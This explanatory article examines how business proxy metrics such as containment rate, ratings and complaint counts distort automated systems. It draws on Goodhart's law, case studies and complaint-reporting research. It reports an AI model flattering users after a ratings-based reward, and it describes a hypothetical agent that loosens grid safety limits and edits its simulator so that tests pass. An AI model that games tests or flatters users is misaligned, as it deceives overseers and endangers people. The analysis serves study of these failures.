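# Proxy metrics in business AI: how optimising complaints, escalations and retention distorts automated systems

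## How a business goal becomes a number that a system optimises

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a business uses in place of something it wants but cannot easily measure. A company with a help line wants its customers' problems solved. Its software has no reliable record of that, but it counts how many customers complain, ask to speak to a person, leave a five-star rating or are still paying six months later. Managers have long used such counts to make decisions. Many businesses now set the same counts as targets for automated systems, such as chat agents that answer customers, feeds that choose the next video and programs that decide who gets a call back. These systems can try far more ways of changing a number than a manager would think of, and some of those ways do nothing for the customer.

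The *goal* is what the business or its customers want, whether or not anyone measures it. A proxy metric becomes a *target* when somebody trains a system to improve it, uses it to choose between systems or pays people for improving it, rather than just watching it on a dashboard. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how freely a system searches for ways to improve its target.

### One goal, step by step

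*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at T-Tech, a technology company, built a chat agent to answer questions about referral bonuses and chose which version to deploy. The business goal was to solve customers' problems. Nobody at the company could directly observe whether a problem was solved, so the team used a proxy it called automation, the share of conversations that close without a human operator (known elsewhere in the industry as the containment rate). The team then made this proxy a target, aiming to raise automation while keeping critical errors below 5% of the conversations that experts reviewed.

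The last step is how the system behaves with customers. In an eight-day trial with about 17,500 conversations per system, the new agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot.

More customers probably got their problems solved, but the automation figure counts customers who gave up along with those who got an answer. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledged that closure "does not necessarily mean resolution", and they tracked other measures too. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and experts found a consultation error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, against 25.9% of the old bot's. Mean satisfaction slipped from 4.45 to 4.38, a difference small enough to be chance. A repeat-contact rate of 28.9% is still high for an agent that closes four in five conversations on its own, even if some of those customers came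 back with a new question.

T-Tech could at least measure its automation rate within days, and that speed is a large part of why firms settle on numbers like it. The 2014 blog post *Optimizing things*, by an engineer who worked on recommender systems, describes a series of proxies. A company wants long-run value, which it cannot test, so it tracks active users or retention, which take weeks or months to move. For a quicker answer, it runs a test on one feature. Finally, an engineer tunes the model's prediction error, which only requires retraining the model. Each successive proxy is faster to measure and less noisy, but further from the company's original goal.

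Five kinds of metric sit on the middle rungs in most consumer businesses.

| Metric | What it records | Who is missing | Why firms use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Reports of a problem from customers | People who had a problem and kept quiet | They arrive unprompted and often describe the fault |
| Escalations | Transfers from an automated system to a human | People who gave up first, or never found out how to ask | The support software logs every one, and each has a known cost |
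| Ratings | A score or a thumb after an interaction | Everyone who skipped the question | Cheap to collect and easy to compare between versions |
| Retention | The share of customers who stay or return in a period | People who left, along with their reasons | Billing records already contain it, and it tracks revenue |
| Engagement | Clicks, viewing time, replies, return visits | People who wanted something the product never offered them | Every session produces plenty of it within hours |

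### Where the number takes hold

The most direct route is a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the method T-Tech used, the model writes several answers to the same customer (eight, in this case), a scoring program gives each one a number, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Automation played no part in that score. Its core was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the answer's factual statements that the agent's retrieved documents and records support, and c is the share of verified facts from a human operator's reply that the answer covers, with an adjustment for whether it meets the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's facts earns 0.3, and one that covers them all earns 1. If an answer covers everything but half its statements lack support, it earns 0.5. The full reward also included a bonus for looking things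 up and penalties for breaking rules.

The team first tried simpler scores, and the results show how closely a model follows its reward. When the reward measured only coverage, an automatic judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's written answers for containing false or unsupported statements or breaking a response rule. Rewarding only support lowered that rate to 24.8%, but just 61.8% of replies addressed what the customer needed, compared with 86.8% under the coverage reward.

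Training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a service agent they built for the food-delivery company Keeta. When they trained it on preferred and rejected replies from a small batch of corrected mistakes, it defaulted to handing customers to staff immediately and passed 15.1% of its simulated cases. The simulation exposed this before release. Keeta also requires a live comparison and a person's approval before a new version replaces the old one.

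That live comparison is a form of the second route, the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines the deciding criterion as a measure of user behaviour, such as clicks or sessions per user, that is "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service". People keep the version that scores best, and the software itself does not learn from the number. Over many rounds, this selection has much the same effect as training.

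The choice of criterion can therefore change which system customers get. T-Tech trained one candidate agent to write like its human operators' reply templates. A judge program, which the team had calibrated against human raters, rated that candidate's style higher in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. In a nine-day live trial, the candidate closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for a plainer rival. Experts also found fewer critical errors in the rival's conversations, so in this case the automation rate was a better basis for choosing an agent than the style score.

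Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, presumably because people who cannot find what they want search again and click on more adverts. Anyone who judged the experiment by those two numbers would have kept the bug. Bing judges such tests by weighing revenue against signs of user experience such as sessions per user, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*.

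Numbers also determine which customers get staff time. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. These agents pass a conversation to staff when the request falls outside their routines, when they cannot retrieve the data, or when their confidence is low. Fin, a customer-service agent that the software company Intercom sells to other businesses, escalates by default when a customer asks for a person or shows frustration. These rules are sensible, but they direct staff towards visible trouble. A customer who politely accepts a wrong answer that the agent gave with high confidence triggers none of them.

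Finally, a company's income can depend on the metric. Intercom charges its clients $0.99 for each "outcome" that Fin delivers. One kind of outcome is an "assumed resolution", in which the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Under the terms, that includes a customer who leaves frustrated. Intercom does not charge if the customer asks for a person, and it deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. It therefore earns $0.99 when a customer gives up for good, but usually nothing when one insists on a person. This does not show that Intercom tunes Fin to make people give up, and clients can set rules that send frustrated customers to staff sooner. But Intercom is the company best placed to improve Fin, and its revenue depends partly on counting customers who stop replying as resolved. In 2026 it reported that more than 7,000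 teams use Fin, with an average resolution rate of 67% by its own count. A support manager whose bonus depends on the same rate has a similar incentive.

### Good diagnostic, poor target

Escalations fall when a chat agent solves more problems, but also when a designer hides the button for reaching a person. As long as nobody has a reason to hide the button, a falling count is decent evidence that the agent has improved, and a manager who only monitors the count will mostly draw the right conclusion. Once the count becomes a target, hiding the button is another way to meet it, and usually an easier one. The manager then needs other evidence to find out which of the two happened.

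In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful for diagnosis, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but using them as a reward probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that several changes acted together and weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

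The A/B test before launch also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its results looked good. Because the model had been trained on the same signal, the test was unlikely to catch the fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

The pattern is older than chatbots. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference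 papers in 1976. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now apply the term "Goodhart's law" to several different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant try to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018).

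Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, proposed a related law in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. The law therefore covers damage to the work itself, as well as the loss of information that Goodhart described. In one of Campbell's examples, employment office staff held quick, ineffective interviews when managers judged them by how many cases they handled. Staff who were judged by how many people they placed in jobs concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

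### The wrong thing and the wrong people

The two employment-office targets failed in different ways. A count of cases measures the wrong thing, because it counts interviews when the goal is to get people jobs. A count of placements is much closer to the goal, but staff can raise it by choosing whom to serve, and it leaves out the people they pass over. Both failures occur in automated systems, and a metric can have either one without the other.

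An average quality score can reward behaviour that has no visible link to sales. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 60 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform on seven qualities, then compared the scores with whether the customer paid. Drawing out the customer's needs correlated with sales (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did good pacing (0.35), but remembering earlier details did not (0.02). The correlation for the average of all seven was only 0.27. The sample is small, and the correlations do not show that better pacing causes sales. Even so, an agent trained on the average could raise its score by remembering more details, with no sign that this brings in more customers. This problem arises even though the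 score covers every conversation in the sample.

Measuring the wrong people is harder to notice, because the number may be accurate for those it covers. Nubank scores customer satisfaction separately for its AI agents and its human staff, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise the AI agents' score by sending hard cases and frustrated users to humans. Suppose an agent serves 80 customers with easy problems, of whom 90% leave satisfied, and 20 with hard ones, of whom 40% do. Its score is 80%. If it sends the 20 to staff, its score rises to 90%, though the other 80 get the same service as before. The 20 may well be better off with staff, but the agent's score would still be 90% if they were left waiting in a queue.

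Customers choose whether to leave a rating. Only 8.8% answered the satisfaction question about T-Tech's new agent, and their average was 4.38 out of 5. The rest are silent customers, whose experience the metric misses because they do not complain, rate or reply. If they would have given 3.4 on average, the true average is about 3.5. If they were content and just busy, and would have given 4.8, the true average is about 4.8. Ten times as many ratings from the same sort of customer would make the 4.38 more precise but would not show which of these two averages is closer to the truth.

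## Why improving a proxy can stop improving the goal

Optimising a metric makes any gap between it and the goal matter more. Choosing the highest-scoring option also selects for any error that inflated its score. Improving a measured outcome may take effort away from an unmeasured one, and a system may find a way to raise its score without helping the goal. In each case, simple algebra shows how far a firm can optimise the metric before the goal stops improving.

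### Picking the winner also picks its error

Suppose a firm tests many versions of a chat agent. Let G be a version's true effect on the share of problems solved, in percentage points above or below the average version, and let P be the effect that the firm's metric shows. Then

P = G + N

where N is error, such as a lucky week or an unusually easy mix of customers. Assume that G and N are independent, that both average zero, and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

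With normal variables, the best estimate of G from P is a fixed multiple of P, written kP. The right k leaves the remainder, G − kP, uncorrelated with P, because any correlation still there would be information that the estimate had wasted. The covariance of G with P is var(G), since N is independent of G, and the variance of P is var(G) + var(N). So var(G) − k(var(G) + var(N)) = 0, which gives

E[G given P] = P × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N))

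If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the fraction is 4/8, or half. A version that scores 6 points above average is then, on average, only 3 points better. The firm still gains by picking the top scorer, and it gains more as it tries more versions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing a basketball team on height alone. It treats this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because the firm can use the formula to discount each score. Discounting can change which version the firm chooses when some scores are noisier than others. If another version scored only 5 points, but in a larger test with an error variance of 1, its expected true effect is 5 × 4/5 = 4 points, so it is a better choice than the version that scored 6.

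All this assumes that the error has nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If cov is the covariance between G and N, the multiplier becomes

(var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(N) + 2cov)

If var(G) = 1, var(N) = 4 and cov = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point on the metric goes with a quarter-point loss on the goal. A containment rate could behave like this if versions differ mainly in how many customers they wear down, and those that wear down more customers also solve fewer problems. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a negative multiplier, but a firm that cannot observe its goal cannot easily check this assumption.

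### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values are much more common, and searching harder can undo the gains from a more limited search.

A hypothetical video service scores new ranking rules by minutes watched per user per week. A rule's true benefit, in minutes viewers are glad they watched, has a standard deviation of 2. The metric is accurate except that one rule in 1,000 triggers a bug that keeps videos playing when nobody is watching, which adds 100 to 5,000 minutes. The service tests a number of rules and keeps the one with the highest score.

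| Rules tried | Chance that at least one has the bug | Average true gain of the winner | Gain if the bug did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 0 | 7.7 |

With 10,000 rules, the top-scoring rule is almost certainly buggy. Its score is the highest the service has ever recorded, but its true benefit is no better than average.

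*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. It considers only the options that score above a threshold on the proxy, then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal among the remaining options falls back to its level without selection, because a very high score usually comes from a very large error rather than a high value of the goal. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal keeps rising.

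In cases between those results, the goal merely stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. They also estimate how selective a firm can safely be. If the goal has a fixed range and the error has a heavy, power-law tail, the firm can narrow its choice to the top 49% of options when the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, to the top 14% at 0.99, and to the top 1% only at 0.99995. If the error is normally distributed, by their approximation a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until the firm is choosing about one option in 50 billion. The power-law limits mark where trouble can begin, but in another of their cases, where the goal also had a heavy tail, the harm began only at around one option in four million.

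Their simulation of a recommender shows that a metric can correlate well with the goal and still be a poor target to optimise. An algorithm recommends content to a viewer whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen, and the metric underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which plenty of analysts would be happy with. Yet the setting that did best on the metric scored 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. These numbers come from a toy model.

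To test whether errors in real scoring systems have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized reward model, programs that score a chat model's answers during training. They found the scores mostly consistent with thin tails. That is mildly reassuring, but they expect that real errors are not independent of the goal, which can make things worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Raising the threshold then drives the goal towards its minimum, below what a random choice would deliver. In this case the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a firm cannot judge its risk from the tail alone.

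### What the metric leaves out

A metric can be free of error and still mislead, because it covers only part of what customers value. Suppose a support team has one unit of effort to divide. It puts m into answering quickly, which the firm measures, and u into making sure that the fix lasts, which the firm does not. So m + u = 1, and the value to customers is

√m + √u

The square roots stand for diminishing returns: the first hour of work on either outcome does more good than the tenth.

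| Effort on speed (m) | Metric (√m) | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 increases value from 1.38 to 1.41, so the firm is right to push the metric at first. Beyond the even split, the metric keeps rising while value falls, and at m = 1 customers are much worse off than at the start. Shifting the last tenth of the effort adds 0.05 to the metric but removes 0.32 of unmeasured value. The firm would not be able to predict this decline from records of the years when m was below 0.5, because the metric and value rise together over that range.

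*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the same problem for any number of outcomes. People value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources prevent them from having more of everything at once. A designer gives the system an objective that depends on only some of these attributes, and the system maximises that objective.

If the system settles anywhere, it leaves every unmentioned attribute at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly to increase an attribute in the metric. This need not be disastrous. In the worked example, the lowest level is zero effort, and customers still get a value of 1.0. The main theorem needs two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned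 attribute must have room to fall a very long way. Total value then ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the designer chose and however the system searches. The first condition is hard to dismiss as a special case because diminishing returns help to create it. The second is less certain in business because customers can cancel, which puts some limit on how badly a firm can treat them.

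Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each and a total of 20. If the feed optimises revenue and quality and lets the others fall to zero, those two rise from 5 to about 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1. Optimising any other pair causes the same kind of loss.

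Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the attributes that the objective omits unchanged while the system works, though they acknowledge that this is hard without a full list of them. They also suggest revising the objective repeatedly so that it targets whichever attributes currently matter most. In the support team's case, at m = 0.3, a little more effort adds value at a rate of 0.91 if it goes into speed and 0.60 if it goes into lasting fixes, so speed is the right target. Past m = 0.5, lasting fixes add more value, and the firm should switch to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an improvement only for small steps, and only if the system wastes nothing.

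Economists had met this problem in deciding how to pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to measured results, and the worker decides how to divide their effort. One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils sit tests of basic skills, while nobody measures whether the pupils learn to think. The best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to

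B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task increases the difficulty of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5 and measurement is perfect, the best bonus is half what it would be if the measured task were the whole job. If the unmeasured task is instead worth three times as much (B₂ = 3), the expression comes to −0.5, and the employer would do best to penalise measured output. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the measured task alone.

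In the starkest case, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, so any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of it into meeting the deadline. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. This assumes the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee.

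Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weak incentives wherever important work goes unmeasured. They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Where an employer cannot measure performance well, they recommend restricting the other activities that compete for a worker's time. They cite evidence from the electronics industry, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. This fits the theory, but it comes from comparing firms and sales districts, not from an experiment.

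A chat agent has no wage, and it does a reasonable job unprompted only if its training has made it do so. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory by splitting an AI agent's behaviour into a share λ that follows its score and a share 1 − λ that follows what its designer really wants. For a measured outcome with true importance w and weight r in the score, they define a distortion index

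D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

For an unmeasured outcome, D is 1 − λ, its lowest value. A firm can estimate these numbers before it releases the agent, which it can rarely do with a human employee.

Suppose λ = 0.6, and customers care equally about a polite tone, accurate answers and proper follow-up. In the score, tone has a weight of 4, accuracy 1.2 and follow-up 0. The index D is then 2.8 for tone, 1.12 for accuracy and 0.4 for follow-up. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to D squared, so tone gets 85% of it, accuracy 14% and follow-up 2%, whereas an even split would serve customers best.

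The example also shows a mistake in the theory. Wang and Huang state that an outcome with D above 1 gets more effort than it should. Accuracy has a D of 1.12, but it gets less than half of its ideal share, which is a third of the budget, because tone takes so much of that limited budget. The ranking holds in this example, and the unmeasured outcome does get too little effort, but a firm should not treat 1 as the line between too much effort and too little.

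They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because any two tools can interact in ways that need checking. If 40% of pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 28 things to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 2,080. A firm that builds two checks per tool would cover 71% of the first total and under 10% of the second. This calculation treats every interaction as equally important, which is unlikely in practice, and they test none of their predictions on real agents. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a metric good enough for a simple bot will miss more of what a complex agent does.

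### Moving the number by another route

Sometimes a metric improves by a route that bypasses the goal, as escalations do when a designer hides the button for reaching a person. Their number is roughly

unsolved problems × share of those customers who find out how to reach a person

Suppose 300 customers have unsolved problems and 80% of them find the button to reach a person. The firm records 240 escalations, and the other 60 customers are stuck without help. The firm can cut escalations to 200 by solving 50 more problems or by redesigning the page so that only two-thirds of the 300 find the button. Solving the problems reduces the number of stuck customers to 50, while the redesign raises it to 100. The firm could not have seen this risk in past data, because nobody had yet moved the button.

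*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores well on both measures while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

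A designer who spots any one of these routes can block it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable system has too many for anyone to list in advance. Under the conditions of their theorem, a fixed objective that judges only outcomes is safe only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The designer has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any others, except perhaps a cluster of similar ones. That is a strong assumption, since people generalise about what is acceptable all the time. The theorem is more relevant to a superhuman system that can act freely than to a support agent with a dozen permitted actions.

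Manheim and Garrabrant's four-way classification partly overlaps with the models above. They use "regressional" for the ordinary selection of error, "extremal" for optimisation that leaves the range where the old relationship held, and "causal" for interventions that break the link between metric and goal. Their "adversarial" type adds other people with aims of their own, whom none of the models above include. Customers who learn that a complaint gets them a faster refund will complain more, which changes what the complaint count means even though the service has not changed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is persuasive, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, whereas with normal,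 independent errors the relationship survives and the firm gets less than it hoped.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A firm can usually optimise a proxy safely when it applies little pressure to improve it, the system can take few actions, and no important outcome outside the metric competes for the same resources.

Choosing between two finished versions of an agent optimises the proxy very little. In the video example, a pair of ranking rules would include a buggy one about 0.2% of the time. T-Tech optimised this mildly when it chose between two trained agents by automation rate, and the experts' error counts supported the same choice. In a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues show that even when a designer can convey only a little about what people want, some proxy, optimised gently enough, does better than no optimisation. The theorem does not establish whether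 a particular firm's metric is such a proxy.

A program that can take only a few actions has few ways to improve a metric without serving the goal. If it only chooses which of five approved answers to send, it can still choose badly, but it cannot hide a button or edit a safety limit. A firm can list everything such a program might do and check whether each action could raise the metric without helping anyone.

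Measured and unmeasured outcomes do not compete for resources when the same effort produces both. Correcting a confusing bill, for example, reduces complaints and also helps customers who would never have complained. Wang and Huang accept that this kind of overlap weakens their result, though some distortion remains unless every unmeasured outcome benefits fully.

A firm does not always need all of these conditions. It can search very hard through harmless options if the errors are small and thin-tailed, and it can push an incomplete metric a short way if it has been neglecting the measured outcome, as the support team had at m = 0.3. But whether the conditions hold depends on the system and its surroundings as much as on the metric. If a firm keeps the same target but replaces a scripted bot with an agent that can issue refunds, close tickets and edit account notes, the agent will have many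 more ways to hit that target.

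## Complaint counts: who is heard and where resources go

A complaint count falls when customers have fewer problems, but also when customers with problems stop reporting them. Because some customers complain far more readily than others, an automated system can also lower the count by prioritising the people who complain most and letting service decline for everyone else.

The expected number of complaints in a month is the sum, over groups of customers, of

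people × problem rate × complaint propensity

The problem rate is the share of a group that has a problem that month. Complaint propensity is the probability that a person with a problem complains about it. The formula assumes one complaint per complainant. If people complain repeatedly, each term must be multiplied by the average number of complaints per complainant.

Suppose a firm has two groups of 10,000 customers each. In group A, 5% have a problem each month and 40% of those complain, which makes 200 complaints. In group B, 10% have a problem but only 10% of those complain, which makes 100 complaints, half as many as group A even though twice as many customers have a problem.

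| What the firm does | Problems in A | Problems in B | All problems | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Prevents a fifth of problems in each group | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 240 |
| Makes complaining harder, so that propensity falls by a fifth | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 240 |
| Moves staff from B to A | 250 | 1,400 | 1,650 | 240 |

All three changes cut complaints by 20%, but preventing problems is the only one the firm's customers always want. Making it harder to complain leaves 60 more people with a problem that the firm never hears about. Moving staff creates 150 extra problems, though it could still be the right decision if A's problems are much more serious than B's. The complaint count doesn't measure how serious the problems are.

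Preventing one problem removes an average of 0.4 complaints in group A and 0.1 in group B. A system that minimises complaints will therefore accept up to four new problems in B to prevent one in A. Nobody has to program this trade-off, because the system can learn from past records which service changes reduce complaints the most.

### How few people complain

Fraud victims are a useful group to study because they have all had a problem, whether or not they complained. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. In about 45% of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. About 30% of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3% complained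 to any government body. Including complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, non-profit organisations that take complaints about companies, raises that share to only 4.8%.

How likely people are to complain also depends on the type of problem. Among people who paid for something that never arrived, 43% complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. At those rates, 100 complaints about missing goods would represent about 230 victims, and 100 complaints about repairs would represent nearly 1,700. A program that ranks problems by the number of complaints would treat the two as equally common. One likely reason is that customers notice when a parcel doesn't arrive but may never find out that a repair was fraudulent.

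*Learning to Love Your Complaining Customers* (Morgeson, Hult and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 11.1% of customers complain, on average across industries. That figure combines the share of customers who have a problem with the share of those who complain about it. It would fit 15% of customers having a problem and 74% of those complaining, or 50% having a problem and 22% of those complaining. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know which customers had a problem.

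### The same fraud, different complaint rates

Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, found a source for that list. In nine completed consumer protection cases, the FTC had both data from a company's customer database, which identified the victims, and at least 150 complaints about the company. Raval matched victims and complainants to 28,604 zip codes and compared how each group's numbers varied with the make-up of the area, taking account of income, education, age, household size and other characteristics. Comparing complainants with victims of the same company separates differences in who complains from differences in who was defrauded.

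As the share of black residents in a zip code rises from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fall by 61%. The same increase in the share of Hispanic residents is associated with a 43% fall. The nine cases ranged from unauthorised charges of about $30 to worthless business coaching that cost thousands of dollars. Analysed separately, six cases showed a statistically significant gap for black areas, and five did for Hispanic areas.

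One of the companies, Ideal Financial, bought details from payday loan applications and charged the applicants for nothing. About one in 1,400 of its roughly two million victims complained. In mostly black zip codes, complaints per head were 82% above the national average, while victims per head were 162% above it. Anyone watching complaints would have seen that these areas had a problem, but not how large it was.

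Raval then tested possible reasons. If people in these areas complained less because they did not know about the fraud or where to report it, the gap should shrink when losses are large, since someone who has lost $2,000 knows it and has good reason to find out where to complain. For black areas the gap was wider in the large-loss cases (80%) than in the small-loss ones (52%). For Hispanic areas it narrowed from 76% to 47% but did not close. Complaints to the Better Business Bureaus showed similar gaps, so distrust of government is not a convincing explanation either. Raval favours a broader lack of social trust. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. This explanation rests largely on ruling out the others. If it is right, telling people how to complain will do little to close the gap.

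These results describe areas, and the people who complain within an area may differ from their neighbours. They also concern reports to agencies, and Raval points out that people may behave differently towards a private company. Anderson found that Latino victims were less likely to complain, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Most complaints in Anderson's surveys went to sellers and payment firms, and so few victims contacted an agency that a gap in agency complaints would be hard to detect. A firm should not apply the 61% to its own help line, but it has no good reason to assume that its customers all complain at the same rate.

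### Changing the form changes the count

How likely people are to complain also depends on how much work it takes. On 22 October 2020 the FTC replaced its online fraud-report form with one that cut the steps from seven to two and let people tell their story in the first step instead of the sixth. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the switch, allowing for trends and the day of the week.

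Online complaints jumped by 28% after an easier form replaced the old one. The number of visitors to the site did not change significantly, but the share who finished a complaint rose by about seven percentage points. Complaints by phone, to the Better Business Bureaus and to another federal agency showed no significant jump, so a sudden wave of fraud is an unlikely cause. A firm that replaced an easy form with one like the old one could expect about 22% fewer online complaints, even if it fixed none of the problems behind them.

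The easier form did not close the racial gap. Judging by complainants' names, reports rose by 31% among white consumers, 27% among black consumers, 24% among Latino consumers and 34% among Asian consumers. Reports shifted somewhat towards areas where victims had been less likely to complain, according to weights that Raval had built to correct for under-reporting. The largest increases were in reports of telemarketing and impostor scams, which reach many people but take money from few of them. The share of complainants who reported a loss did not change, so the evidence that the new complaints were milder is only partial. Still, complaints made before and after a firm improves its form are unlikely to be fully comparable.

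### The case for wanting more complaints

The FTC wanted more reports because they help it find fraud. Claes Fornell, the founder of the American Customer Satisfaction Index, argues in *The Satisfied Customer* (2018) that ordinary firms should want more complaints too. He advises them to maximise complaints relative to the number of dissatisfied customers, which means raising complaint propensity. Most dissatisfied customers buy elsewhere without complaining to the company, often after criticising it to other people. A complaint gives the company a chance to keep the customer, and it may reveal a fault that affects others. Fornell thinks that too many companies instead make complaining "costly, difficult, or unpleasant".

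Suppose 1,000 customers have a problem each month, 20% of them complain, and the firm solves 80% of the problems it hears about. It receives 200 complaints, and 840 customers are left with an unsolved problem. The firm then prevents a quarter of the problems and makes complaining easier, so 40% of the remaining 750 customers complain. It still solves 80% of the problems it hears about. Complaints rise to 300, so a manager whose bonus depended on reducing them would lose it, even though unsolved problems fall to 510.

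Some older research supports the idea that barriers to complaining push dissatisfaction elsewhere. Blodgett, Wakefield and Barnes (1995), in *The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior*, found that whether dissatisfied customers seek redress, or leave and criticise the seller, depends mainly on how likely they think they are to get redress. Bolfing (1989), in *How do Customers Express Dissatisfaction*, likewise found that customers turn to negative word of mouth when a service firm makes it hard to complain. The firm then records fewer complaints while its reputation suffers.

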